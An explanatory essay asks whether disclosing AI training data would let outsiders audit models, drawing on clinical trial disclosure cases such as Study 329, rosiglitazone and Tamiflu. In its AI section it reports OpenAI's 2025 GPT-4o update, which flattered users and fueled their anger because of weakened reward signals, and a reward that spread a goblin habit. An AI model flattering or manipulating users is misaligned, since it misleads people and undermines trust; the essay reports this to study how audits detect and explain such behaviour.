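# Would mandatory training data disclosure let outsiders audit AI models? Evidence from clinical trial data

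## Training data, trial data and what an audit must find out

Training data disclosure means telling people outside an AI company what text, images and other files a model learned from. Together, these files are the model's training corpus. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish descriptions of the corpus, and some people want the data itself opened. They argue partly that external auditors might use the data to work out how a model tends to behave, where it is biased and what dangers it poses, and why. An external auditor is a person or body outside the developer that investigates a model and can report what it finds.

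Medicine has been through a similar dispute. Drug companies test their own products on patients, and for a long time they shared the detailed records only with regulators. Over about two decades, lawsuits, new rules and persistent researchers forced the release of many of those records, and outsiders used them to check the companies' claims. In both fields, a company knows far more about its product than anyone else does and has commercial reasons to keep it that way. How far the medical evidence applies to AI depends on what the two kinds of record contain.

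### How a language model is made

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer trains the model on a huge body of mostly web text, adjusting the weights to make the actual next words more likely. Commercial developers often keep that text secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model, released with its training data and code as well as its weights, so anyone can count what was left after each stage.

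Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team then added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve math, code and question answering, and 50 to 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. The data in all three stages consists of documents, which is what most people picture when they hear "training data."

Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers. For the smaller version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, it began with about 2.27 million example answers for the model to imitate, many of them written by other models. The team then used 200,000 preference pairs, each a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The better answers came from a mid-sized model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse ones from a tiny model in the same family. Training a development version simply to imitate the better answers lowered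 its average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer them over the worse ones raised the score to 72.9. Someone who read only the better answers could not have told whether training on them would raise or lower the model's score.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the standard formula for what the developer tries to maximize:

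J(θ) = E[ r(o) ], with q ∼ D and o ∼ π_θ(· | q)

Here D is a collection of prompts, q is one prompt from it, π_θ is the model with its current weights θ, o is the answer the model writes, and r(o) is the reward for that answer. Training changes θ to raise the average reward. Only D is a dataset in the ordinary sense. The model writes the answers during training, and r is software, either a second model trained on people's preferences or a set of rules that checks an answer against a reference.

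Olmo 3 had about 105,000 such prompts. A program checked the math answers, test cases checked the code, and another language model scored open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1. The training method then compared each answer's reward with the average for its group. If two answers out of eight pass a math check, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The method uses these differences to update the model's weights. A developer could publish every prompt and still leave out what the grader rewarded. A law that covers only "data" may not cover rewards and graders, because they are not a corpus.

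### Detecting, explaining and predicting

People who call for audits often run together three jobs that need different evidence.

Detecting a behavior means establishing that the model does it, for example that a hiring system discriminates by gender or race. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues think an auditor could not tell this from the training data, because the same dataset can produce a fair or an unfair system depending on how the developer uses it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can correct for a lopsided dataset during training by giving extra weight to examples from an underrepresented group. A representative dataset is therefore, in their words, "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. An auditor who can query the finished system can test for bias more directly by submitting applications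 that differ only in the applicant's gender and comparing the results. Cen and colleagues liken this to crash-testing a car. They see a smaller use for the training data, as evidence of whether the company took care to clean and balance it.

Explaining a model's behavior means finding its cause, which testing the finished model rarely establishes. Flattery is an example of a disposition, a stable tendency in how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own early assessment, attributes much of the problem to rewards. OpenAI had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been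 limiting flattery.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious but better documented case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins often. Usage data was enough to detect the habit, because the word's frequency in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Finding the cause took much more evidence. Staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They then compared answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, and found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many more mentions of goblins, and OpenAI describes a loop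 in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples for later models. An outsider with only those examples would have found the mentions of goblins, but probably not the reward that encouraged them.

Predicting means saying before release what a model will do in use. It matters most for hazards that nobody wants to discover through use, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. OpenAI says it tests for that ability, and for help with cyberattacks, before releasing potentially frontier models. The flattery episode shows that prediction can fail even for a mild problem. The automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. In the goblin case, GPT-5.5 was already in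 training when staff found the cause, so it had the habit too. An advantage of a corpus over any test is that much of it exists before the model does.

### What trials and training corpora can disclose

A clinical trial produces records at several levels of detail. The least detailed is the register entry, a public notice that the trial exists. Since 2004 a group of leading medical journals has refused to consider trials whose sponsors did not register them before enrolling patients. The World Health Organization's list of 20 items for such entries includes the sponsor, the type of study and the outcomes the trial will measure. Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, treat registration as the base of a pyramid, because it lets outsiders notice when a trial disappears or someone changes its outcomes partway through. Summary results, posted on the same registers, add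 totals for the main outcomes and for adverse events. The journal article gives the investigators' account in a few pages.

A clinical study report is the full account of a trial that a company writes for drug regulators. It often runs to thousands of pages (Institute of Medicine, *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, 2014) and includes the trial's protocol and analysis plan (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, 2012). Companies can release it without its most sensitive parts. When Roche gave researchers its reports on five trials of the weight-loss drug orlistat, it held back the two modules that listed individual patients (*Reporting of harms outcomes*).

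Those listings belong to the next level, individual participant data, which are the row-by-row records of each patient with names removed. The level below that consists of the case report forms. ACRP's *Case Report Form (CRF)*, using the definition in the international guideline on good clinical practice, describes these as the forms on which the trial doctor records what the protocol requires about each participant. The difference between the two levels matters because producing data for analysis involves many choices. Zarin and Tse give the example of a cancer trial that measures change in tumor size. Somebody has to choose a scanner, convert images into measurements, decide what to do about unreadable scans and settle which patients to count. Many of these choices are no longer visible by the time the data are ready for analysis, and only someone with the earlier records can make them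 differently.

Clinical study reports contain much more information than register entries or journal articles. *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, 2020) compared documents from the same 24 studies. The median study report had 1,351 pages, the register entry 32 and the journal article 11. The articles held 31% of the data points on harms that the study reports held. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) examined 101 trials. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, compared with 39% for articles and registry reports combined. Journal articles also omit some details of method. In *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, which covers two antipsychotic drugs, all 35 study reports described how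 the trial kept people from knowing who got which treatment, but only 19 of 33 journal articles did.

The levels do not form a strict order of completeness, however. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 202 trials and found complete reporting of serious adverse events for 99% of them on the public register and 63% in the journal articles, so a standard form with compulsory fields produced more complete reporting than the experts' prose. More detail does not always change the results either. Jørgensen and colleagues pooled the vaccine results separately from each type of document and found no significant differences between the estimates, although the less detailed documents held too little data for about half of the comparisons on benefits. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) argued against releasing raw records routinely.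 They are bulky and sensitive, most secondary research does not need them, and an outsider with a specific doubt can request them case by case.

Shen and colleagues set out a comparable scale for training data. The lowest level is a description of what a dataset contains, where it came from and how the developer processed it. Access to the data itself starts with membership queries, in which an outsider submits a document and learns whether the dataset includes it. Samples come next, and then the full dataset. The level an outsider needs depends on the question. A description can show whether a dataset contains any personal information, but people need a membership query to find out whether it contains their own name. Researchers also need one to check whether exam questions leaked into training. Judging how well a dataset represents society takes a large random sample or the full dataset.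 The California and EU laws go no further than descriptions, which are also very hard to check from outside because a model can memorize a text without ever reproducing it.

| Detail | Clinical trial | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Register entry | Account of contents, processing and origin |
| Results | Summary results, journal article, clinical study report | No equivalent |
| Answer about one item | No equivalent | Yes/no membership query |
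| Part of the records | No separate level | Samples |
| All records, cleaned | Individual participant data | Full dataset |
| Records before cleaning | Case report forms | No separate level |

### Records of effects and records of inputs

The gap in the second row of the table is the main difference between the two fields. Trial data record what a product did to people, while a training corpus records what went into a product. A row of participant data shows, for example, that a patient took the drug for six weeks and had a heart attack in the fourth. Because other patients took a placebo or a rival drug, a reader can estimate how much of the harm the treatment caused. A typical row in a corpus is a web page that somebody wrote with no thought of the model. To connect that page to the model's behavior, an auditor has to account for everything the developer did in between. The closest equivalent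 in medicine would be a factory's manufacturing records, which show what is in a tablet but not whether it works.

The distinction between training data and trial data is less clear in post-training. Thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users record how people responded to one version of a model, and were then used to train the next. The rewarded goblin answers were also a model's output before they became training data. Very little of a pretraining corpus consists of model outputs or people's responses to them.

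A developer's own test results are a closer match to trial data. OpenAI describes several kinds of test: automated tests of skills and personality, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety tests, attempts by insiders and outsiders to provoke harmful behavior, and A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. An A/B test resembles a clinical trial in design. Secrecy about these results is less damaging than secrecy about trials because an outsider with access to a model can rerun many of the tests, whereas nobody can cheaply repeat a drug trial on thousands of patients. But outsiders can rerun the tests only while that version of the model is available. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, and from then on the company's own files were the main evidence of how the model had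 behaved before launch.

Like any record a company designs for itself, those files can miss problems the company did not test for. A clinical trial will tend to undercount a side effect if its forms have no box for it. Similarly, OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Its headline scores would have looked reassuring if it had published them that April, although a few testers had warned that the model felt slightly off.

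## Paroxetine and rosiglitazone: what GlaxoSmithKline's trial data showed outsiders

Paroxetine is an antidepressant, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. In the mid-1990s its maker, SmithKline Beecham, tested it on adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. Psychiatrists at 12 centers in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

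The FDA, the US drug regulator, never approved paroxetine for children. Doctors could still prescribe it to them, but the company could not lawfully promote that use. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents released in a lawsuit, says the company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to children. It also says a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The named authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten.

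Study 329 was one of several trials of paroxetine in depressed children and the first to be published. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the company formed when SmithKline Beecham merged with a rival in 2000. The suit alleged that GSK had committed consumer fraud by suppressing some trial data and misreporting the rest, creating a false impression that the drug worked and was safe in children. GSK settled that August and agreed to post its trial results online.

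The agreement covered all of GSK's drugs, although the lawsuit concerned only one. GSK posted the main text of its clinical study reports for the children's trials of paroxetine, and short summaries of results for most other trials. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* describes a March 2013 search of the register that found 371 summaries for paroxetine alone. Because GSK had to list every trial, the researchers did not worry that it had left out trials with disappointing results.

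### A heart attack signal from the register

The register's best-known use involved rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999, and GSK sold it as Avandia. Its main trials measured blood sugar, and too many patients dropped out, so the trials provided little evidence on whether the drug prevented or caused heart attacks, a leading cause of death in people with diabetes.

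Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic looked for an answer across many trials in *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction* (2007). They searched the published literature, the FDA's website and GSK's register for randomized trials that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a control group not taking rosiglitazone, and recorded heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular causes. Of 116 candidates, 42 qualified, with 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on a placebo or another treatment. Doshi and colleagues judge that the public release of unpublished results was "critical to uncovering the evidence of harm."

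Heart attacks were rare in these trials. Most of the trials were small, and many recorded only one or two, far too few to show anything alone. Pooling them makes the numbers larger, but simply adding up the columns gives the wrong answer. Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the control groups, in two large trials called ADOPT and DREAM and a set of smaller ones. Trials without a single heart attack are left out of this table:

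| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks in control groups |
|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) |
| Smaller trials | 44 of 10,285 (0.43%) | 22 of 6,106 (0.36%) |
| Simple total | 86 of 14,376 (0.60%) | 72 of 11,635 (0.62%) |

Rosiglitazone looks worse in every row except the total, where it looks slightly better. This is because ADOPT followed patients for years, so many had heart attacks, and it had twice as many control patients as rosiglitazone patients. It therefore adds far more heart attacks to the control column than to the rosiglitazone column.

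The remedy is to compare patients only with others in the same trial and then combine the comparisons. Nissen and Wolski used a standard technique for rare events, the Peto method. For each trial it takes the total number of heart attacks and works out how many would have fallen in the rosiglitazone group if the drug made no difference. DREAM had 24 heart attacks and split its patients evenly, so the expected number is 12. The actual number was 15, an excess of 3. In ADOPT a third of the patients took rosiglitazone, so about 22.8 of its 68 heart attacks would be expected there. The actual number was 27, an excess of 4.2. The pooled result is

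ln(OR) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

where O is the observed number of heart attacks on the drug in each trial, E is the expected number, and V is the variance of O, which measures how far chance alone might move it. OR is the odds ratio, the odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone divided by the odds without it. A value of 1 means no difference.

The odds ratio for heart attack with rosiglitazone was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. For cardiovascular death it was 1.64, with an interval of 0.98 to 2.74, which just includes no effect. The published figures imply about 13 more heart attacks than expected among nearly 28,000 patients. At a baseline risk of about 0.6%, an odds ratio of 1.43 means two or three extra heart attacks for every 1,000 people treated. Even a risk this small for each patient is serious in a widely used drug.

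In May 2007 the FDA told patients on rosiglitazone to talk to their doctors about the risk, advice that NEJM Journal Watch attributes largely to this analysis. GSK had already given the FDA its own analysis in 2006, which used patient records from 42 trials and found a 31% higher rate of heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The register let outsiders reach a similar finding independently and publish it.

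### What more detailed records did to the signal

An excess of 13 heart attacks is a fragile result, and critics first challenged the method. The Peto formula leaves out any trial in which nobody had a heart attack, because such a trial adds zero to both sums. Diamond, Bax and Kaul (2007), in *Uncertain Effects of Rosiglitazone on the Risk for Myocardial Infarction and Cardiovascular Death*, kept those trials by adding a small constant to each count. Their odds ratios were lower and no longer statistically significant. Nissen and Wolski had also acknowledged that they had only totals for each trial, so they could not tell when each heart attack happened or analyze the time patients spent at risk.

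GSK's main reply was RECORD, a trial designed to study cardiovascular outcomes. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and reported its final results in 2009. The number of patients who died of cardiovascular causes or were admitted to hospital for them was almost equal, at 321 with rosiglitazone and 323 without. There were 64 heart attacks with rosiglitazone and 56 without, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63. (A hazard ratio compares how quickly events accumulate, and can be read here much like an odds ratio.) The interval includes both no effect and Nissen and Wolski's 1.43, so RECORD could not show that they were wrong. The trial also confirmed another danger of rosiglitazone, which about doubled the rate of heart failure.

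RECORD also had a weakness in its design, because doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and that knowledge can affect which events a doctor reports for review. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer at the FDA, examined a sample of RECORD's case report forms and argued that the trial had missed or mishandled heart problems, more often in ways that favored rosiglitazone. That September the FDA restricted the drug to patients who could not manage on other drugs, and the European regulator suspended it.

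The FDA also required GSK to have the events in RECORD judged again. A team at Duke University reviewed the records and searched for missed events without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Its results, which Mahaffey and colleagues published in 2013, hardly differed from the originals. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.13 instead of 1.14. Later that year, the FDA announced that it would lift the restrictions. Marciniak's sample had given good reason to doubt the trial, and resolving that doubt took a full second review of the same patients.

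By then GSK was letting approved researchers analyze individual participant data. Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained these data for 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They could compare 29 of the trials with the summaries used in earlier analyses, and in 26 the patient records showed more heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski's counts had therefore been too low. But the better counts did not strengthen the heart attack finding. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.51. It was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) for heart failure and 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) for a combined measure of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths.

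Thirteen years of increasingly detailed disclosure did not fully settle the original question. Rosiglitazone causes heart failure and may cause some heart attacks. Most of the trials were too short and too small to count heart attacks well, and disclosing more of their data could not change that. The summaries were still enough to raise an alarm and make regulators investigate further.

### Reopening Study 329

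In January 2012 the researcher Peter Doshi noticed that GSK's website was missing eight appendices cited in the company's report on Study 329, the trial that had started all this. Doshi wrote to the attorney general's office, which contacted GSK, and the company posted seven of them. They came to almost 5,500 pages and included the trial's protocol and a list of every patient's adverse events. For the eighth, which was meant to hold the case report forms, GSK posted a file with no forms in it.

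The next year Doshi and others started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative. They asked companies to publish their missing trials and correct their misleading ones, and announced that outsiders would do so if the companies did not. GSK replied that it did not consider the 2001 article "false, fraudulent or misleading." *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalyzed the trial according to its original protocol.

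The protocol named two main measures of whether the drugs worked. One was the change in the patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, a clinician's rating from 0 to 52 on which higher is worse. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Differences that large between the three groups would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap between paroxetine and placebo was 1.6 points, and before the trial the company had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The other measure was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. That share was 67% on paroxetine, 59% on imipramine and 55% on placebo, differences that could also have arisen by chance.

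None of these figures contradicted the company's own report. The 2001 article had reached a favorable conclusion by relying on four measures that the protocol did not mention, the only ones with statistically significant results. GSK's report compared each drug with placebo on 28 measures, using two ways of handling patients who dropped out, for a total of 112 tests. Even if neither drug had any effect, five or six of those tests would be expected to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. To guard against this, the protocol required a single test across all three groups first, and allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if that test was positive. Keller's team and the company compared the pairs without doing that test first.

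The original authors defended their choice of measures by arguing that the Hamilton scale works poorly in young people. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, replied that two of the four added measures also came from the Hamilton scale, and that the four measures were significant only in the eighth and final week. According to GSK's report, the company planned the extra measures before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, but GSK never produced the plan despite repeated requests. The reanalysts have a much stronger case on whether paroxetine worked.

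The question of harm depended more on judgment. When a patient in a trial has a problem, the doctor writes it down in ordinary words, and the company translates those words into terms from a coding dictionary so that it can count them. SmithKline Beecham's dictionary turned suicidal thoughts and acts into "emotional lability," and aggression into "hostility." Le Noury and colleagues went back to the doctors' words and coded them again with the dictionary that the FDA and GSK now use, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. The number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behavior changed with each account:

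| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the last increase comes from counting events that occurred in the weeks when patients were tapering off the drug. The company had assigned those events to a later phase of the study.

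The article's presentation of side effects hid the difference further. It listed only those that affected at least 5% of patients, so a problem such as agitation could be left out if cases were split among "anxiety," "nervousness" and "hyperkinesis" and no single label reached the threshold. The article also grouped psychiatric problems with headache and dizziness, which are common whatever a patient takes. Those two symptoms made up 47% of the "nervous system" events on paroxetine and 77% of those on placebo. After moving them to another category, the reanalysis counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

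Keller and some of the original co-authors accused the reanalysts of bias. The team did have competing interests, since David Healy had testified as an expert for plaintiffs suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyze company documents about Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues also concede that others might code some cases differently, including three suicidal cases. Even if all three were paroxetine patients and were excluded, eight suicidal cases would remain on paroxetine, compared with two on placebo. The team ran no statistical tests on harms because it knew of no valid way to interpret them. The groups were small, so the exact size of the risk is uncertain.

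Similar relabeling also occurred in other trials. *Duty to Warn* recounts that Sharma and colleagues read clinical study reports on paroxetine and three other antidepressants and found suicide attempts recorded as "emotional lability" or "worsening depression." Such errors also spread to later research. According to Jureidini and colleagues, one analysis that found no significant difference in suicidal behavior between paroxetine and placebo used numbers from the 2001 article.

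### Which findings needed which records

Zarin and Tse use Study 329 to argue that outsiders don't always need the most detailed data. They think proper registration and summary results would have dealt with most of what went wrong, and that only the relabeled suicidal events required the case report forms. The reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues suggests that a less detailed record was enough even for those events. They trace all 11 paroxetine cases to the clinical study report and its appendices. One appendix, public since 2012, printed the doctors' own words next to the company's codes.

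The team read the forms of 93 patients, 31 of them on paroxetine, and found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that the company had never copied into its listings. Twelve of these events were psychiatric. The forms also helped to show why patients had left the trial. The reanalysis attributed five withdrawals on paroxetine to suicidal behavior, while the company had recorded none for that reason during the main phase, apart from one overdose. But the listings had omitted 14% of the paroxetine events and 13% of the placebo events found in the forms checked, so these omissions did little to distort the comparison between the two groups.

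| What outsiders learned | Least detailed record that could show it |
|---|---|
| Other trials of paroxetine in children existed | Register entry |
| The 2001 article relied on unplanned measures | Protocol or dated register entry |
| Paroxetine did no better than placebo on the planned measures | Summary results |
| Suicidal behavior had a milder label | Clinical study report with patient listings |
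| Some adverse events never reached the listings | Case report forms |
| Rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks | Summary results |
| The rosiglitazone summaries omitted heart attacks | Individual participant data |
| A second review of RECORD gave nearly the same result | Case report forms and other patient records |

Details of the release matter as much as its level. If GSK had removed the patient listings from its report, as Roche did with orlistat, outsiders would probably not have seen the doctors' wording. Zarin and Tse warn of a similar problem with plans to share individual participant data only after coding. Such a file would already record a suicidal teenager as a case of "emotional lability," and anyone who reanalyzed it would repeat the mistake. Many of those plans also apply only after a trial is published in a journal, so they would exempt the unpublished trials that had worried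 New York.

Trial records are most like a developer's test results. An AI rule modeled on the 2004 settlement would therefore require developers to post the results of every test of every model, including unflattering results and the raw answers behind the scores. It might not require them to disclose any training data.

### What the reanalysis cost

The difficulty of reading the Study 329 records helps explain why few outside teams republish someone else's trial. After months of correspondence, GSK agreed to show the team about 77,000 pages of case report forms, but only through a remote desktop on GSK's own system, which the researchers nicknamed the "periscope." They could see one page at a time and could not print, annotate or sort the pages. In practice only one person, Joanna Le Noury, could do the reading, with a colleague to help on unclear cases. At least 1,000 pages were missing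 from the forms they checked.

Reading the 93 forms, 34% of the total, took about a thousand hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. At the same pace, all 275 would have taken a year and a half. The team had no specific funding, and its members exchanged more than 250,000 words of email over two years. They chose the forms of patients who had left the trial and of eight others who, according to the company's report, had become suicidal. This was a sensible way to look for serious harm, but nobody can extrapolate the number of missing events to the other 182 patients.

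Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained about the system during the reanalysis, in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*. Shannon (2014) replied for GSK, in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis*, that the company had built the system to help research and was sorry about the team's difficulties. A company has reason to control access to teenagers' psychiatric records, even with the names removed. But the restrictions also limited how much of the evidence anyone could check, and the useful work on efficacy and suicidal behavior relied largely on documents that GSK had already had to make public.

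### A correction still pending

Disclosure did not make the journal correct the article. The campaign group Healthy Skepticism had been asking for a retraction for years when it sought support from Keller's university in 2011. The dean of medicine refused, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2013), the university's student newspaper. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges covering several drugs. The charges included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading article about Study 329. The journal attached no warning to the article even after the reanalysis appeared in 2015.

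The first one came on September 30, 2025, when the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that tells readers an article is under question. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reports that other papers had by then cited the article 451 times, some approvingly. Doshi criticized the notice for mentioning "concerns that have been raised" without listing any. According to the notice, a review is under way.

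Three weeks earlier, the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. Murgatroyd had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking paroxetine. He wanted a court to order a retraction and argued that selling the article broke a Washington, D.C., consumer protection law. Murgatroyd and Jureidini believe the lawsuit prompted the notice. The journal's owner would not discuss the review.

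A judge dismissed the case on March 24, 2026, without ruling on whether the article was misleading. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), the law covers things that people buy for personal or household use, and Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown that a journal article is one of them. Murgatroyd could still sue on other grounds and was considering doing so. In early April 2026, almost 25 years after publication, the journal had not announced the result of its review, and the article remained in print with the notice attached.

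## Tamiflu and the fight over regulators' files

GSK's records became public because a state sued the company. Drug regulators hold similar reports from every company whose drugs they assess, and for decades they kept most of these reports confidential. The best-known attempt to open those files concerned Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an influenza drug sold by the Swiss company Roche.

### Ten trials and a stockpile

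The FDA approved Tamiflu in 1999. Governments wanted it for the early days of an influenza pandemic, before anyone could make a vaccine, and it was the only drug of its class that patients could swallow. GSK's rival drug zanamivir, sold as Relenza, is an inhaled powder. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu.

Governments were paying for a drug they expected to do more than shorten illness. The US health department said Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions and save lives, and regulators in Europe and Australia said it would reduce complications. Doshi and colleagues trace most, and perhaps all, of these claims to a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues. With Roche's support, Kaiser's team pooled ten trials that the company had run in the late 1990s. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 1.7% of those on placebo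 were hospitalised, compared with 0.7% of those on Tamiflu.

The FDA knew about the same trials and reached a different conclusion. It required Tamiflu's label to state that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. It never approved Tamiflu for preventing transmission of the virus, although the World Health Organization's plan for containing a new pandemic assumed that the drug could do so. But the FDA did not challenge the health department or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when they made much stronger claims than the label allowed.

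Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, had relied on the 2003 paper in an earlier review of influenza drugs. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane's reviewers therefore could not check the paper's result. They questioned the claim about complications in their next update and asked Roche for the data.

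### Four years of requests

Roche first said in October 2009 that it could not send the data because another group of experts was starting a similar analysis. It then offered the reviewers a contract that would have made everything they received confidential and required them to promise "not to disclose … the existence and terms of this Agreement." They refused because a Cochrane review has to show readers where its numbers come from. Proposals to show AI training data only to approved auditors also raise the question of what the auditors could publish.

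That December the reviewers set out their doubts in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Roche replied there that it was happy to have its data reviewed. It promised to put "full study reports" for the ten trials on a password-protected site within days, and to give access to physicians and scientists doing legitimate analyses.

The reviewers received about 3,200 pages, which covered only some sections of the ten reports. They did not notice at first that anything was missing, and Roche later said it had thought they were satisfied. The missing material included the trial protocols and the full history of changes to them. In Study 329, the protocol had exposed the unplanned measures.

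The reviewers asked for the rest and for reports on other Tamiflu trials they had identified. Doshi and colleagues list the answers they received over the next year and a half. Roche said that 3,200 pages was more than outsiders usually got without a confidentiality agreement, and mentioned patients' privacy and intellectual property. It questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they had copied journalists into their emails. It asked for their plan of analysis, which they sent in December 2010. In April 2011 it told them, "You have all the detail you need to undertake a review." It added that assessing the benefits and risks of medicines in detail was regulators' job.

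Some of these concerns were reasonable, and the reviewers accepted that Roche had duties to patients and could fairly ask for a plan of analysis. But Roche never explained in detail which pages would harm a patient or help a competitor if released, and its objections changed as the reviewers answered them.

The reviewers made more progress when they asked a regulator instead of the company. In 2011 they sent a freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union. EMA sent them tens of thousands of pages with few redactions, and they found nothing commercially sensitive in the documents. They also discovered that EMA did not have complete reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Freedom of information laws give access only to what an agency has collected, and regulators do not routinely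 collect AI training data.

Even these incomplete reports showed why journal articles were a poor basis for a review. Serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published papers reported none. The reports also gave Roche's reasons for classifying a case of pneumonia as either a complication of influenza or an adverse event. The classification matters because an analysis of complications may leave out cases filed as adverse events.

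The reviewers and the *BMJ* kept up public pressure, and the full reports arrived in late 2013, according to the MDedge news report *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*. A parallel campaign obtained GSK's reports on zanamivir. The reviewers then put about 150,000 pages online for anyone to download. Heneghan, Jefferson and Doshi, three of the reviewers, say that the World Health Organization, the CDC and its European counterpart had never reviewed these reports, even though governments around the world had stockpiled the drugs.

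### What the complete reports showed

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is based on 107 clinical study reports and comments from American, European and Japanese regulators. Its formal analysis covered 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants and 26 trials of zanamivir with 14,628.

Adults who took Tamiflu began to feel relief after 6.3 days instead of 7, or 16.8 hours sooner. Otherwise healthy children felt relief 29 hours sooner, but the drug had no effect in children with asthma. When taken preventively, it reduced the share of people who developed influenza symptoms by about 3 percentage points, so roughly 33 people had to take it to prevent one symptomatic case. It had no clear effect on infections without symptoms, which weakened the case for using it to stop the virus from spreading.

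The evidence for the larger claims was much weaker. Among adults treated for influenza, hospital admissions were 0.15 percentage points lower with Tamiflu, or one to two fewer per 1,000 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about eight fewer to nine more. Complications that doctors classed as serious, or that made patients leave the trial, were also about as common with Tamiflu as with placebo.

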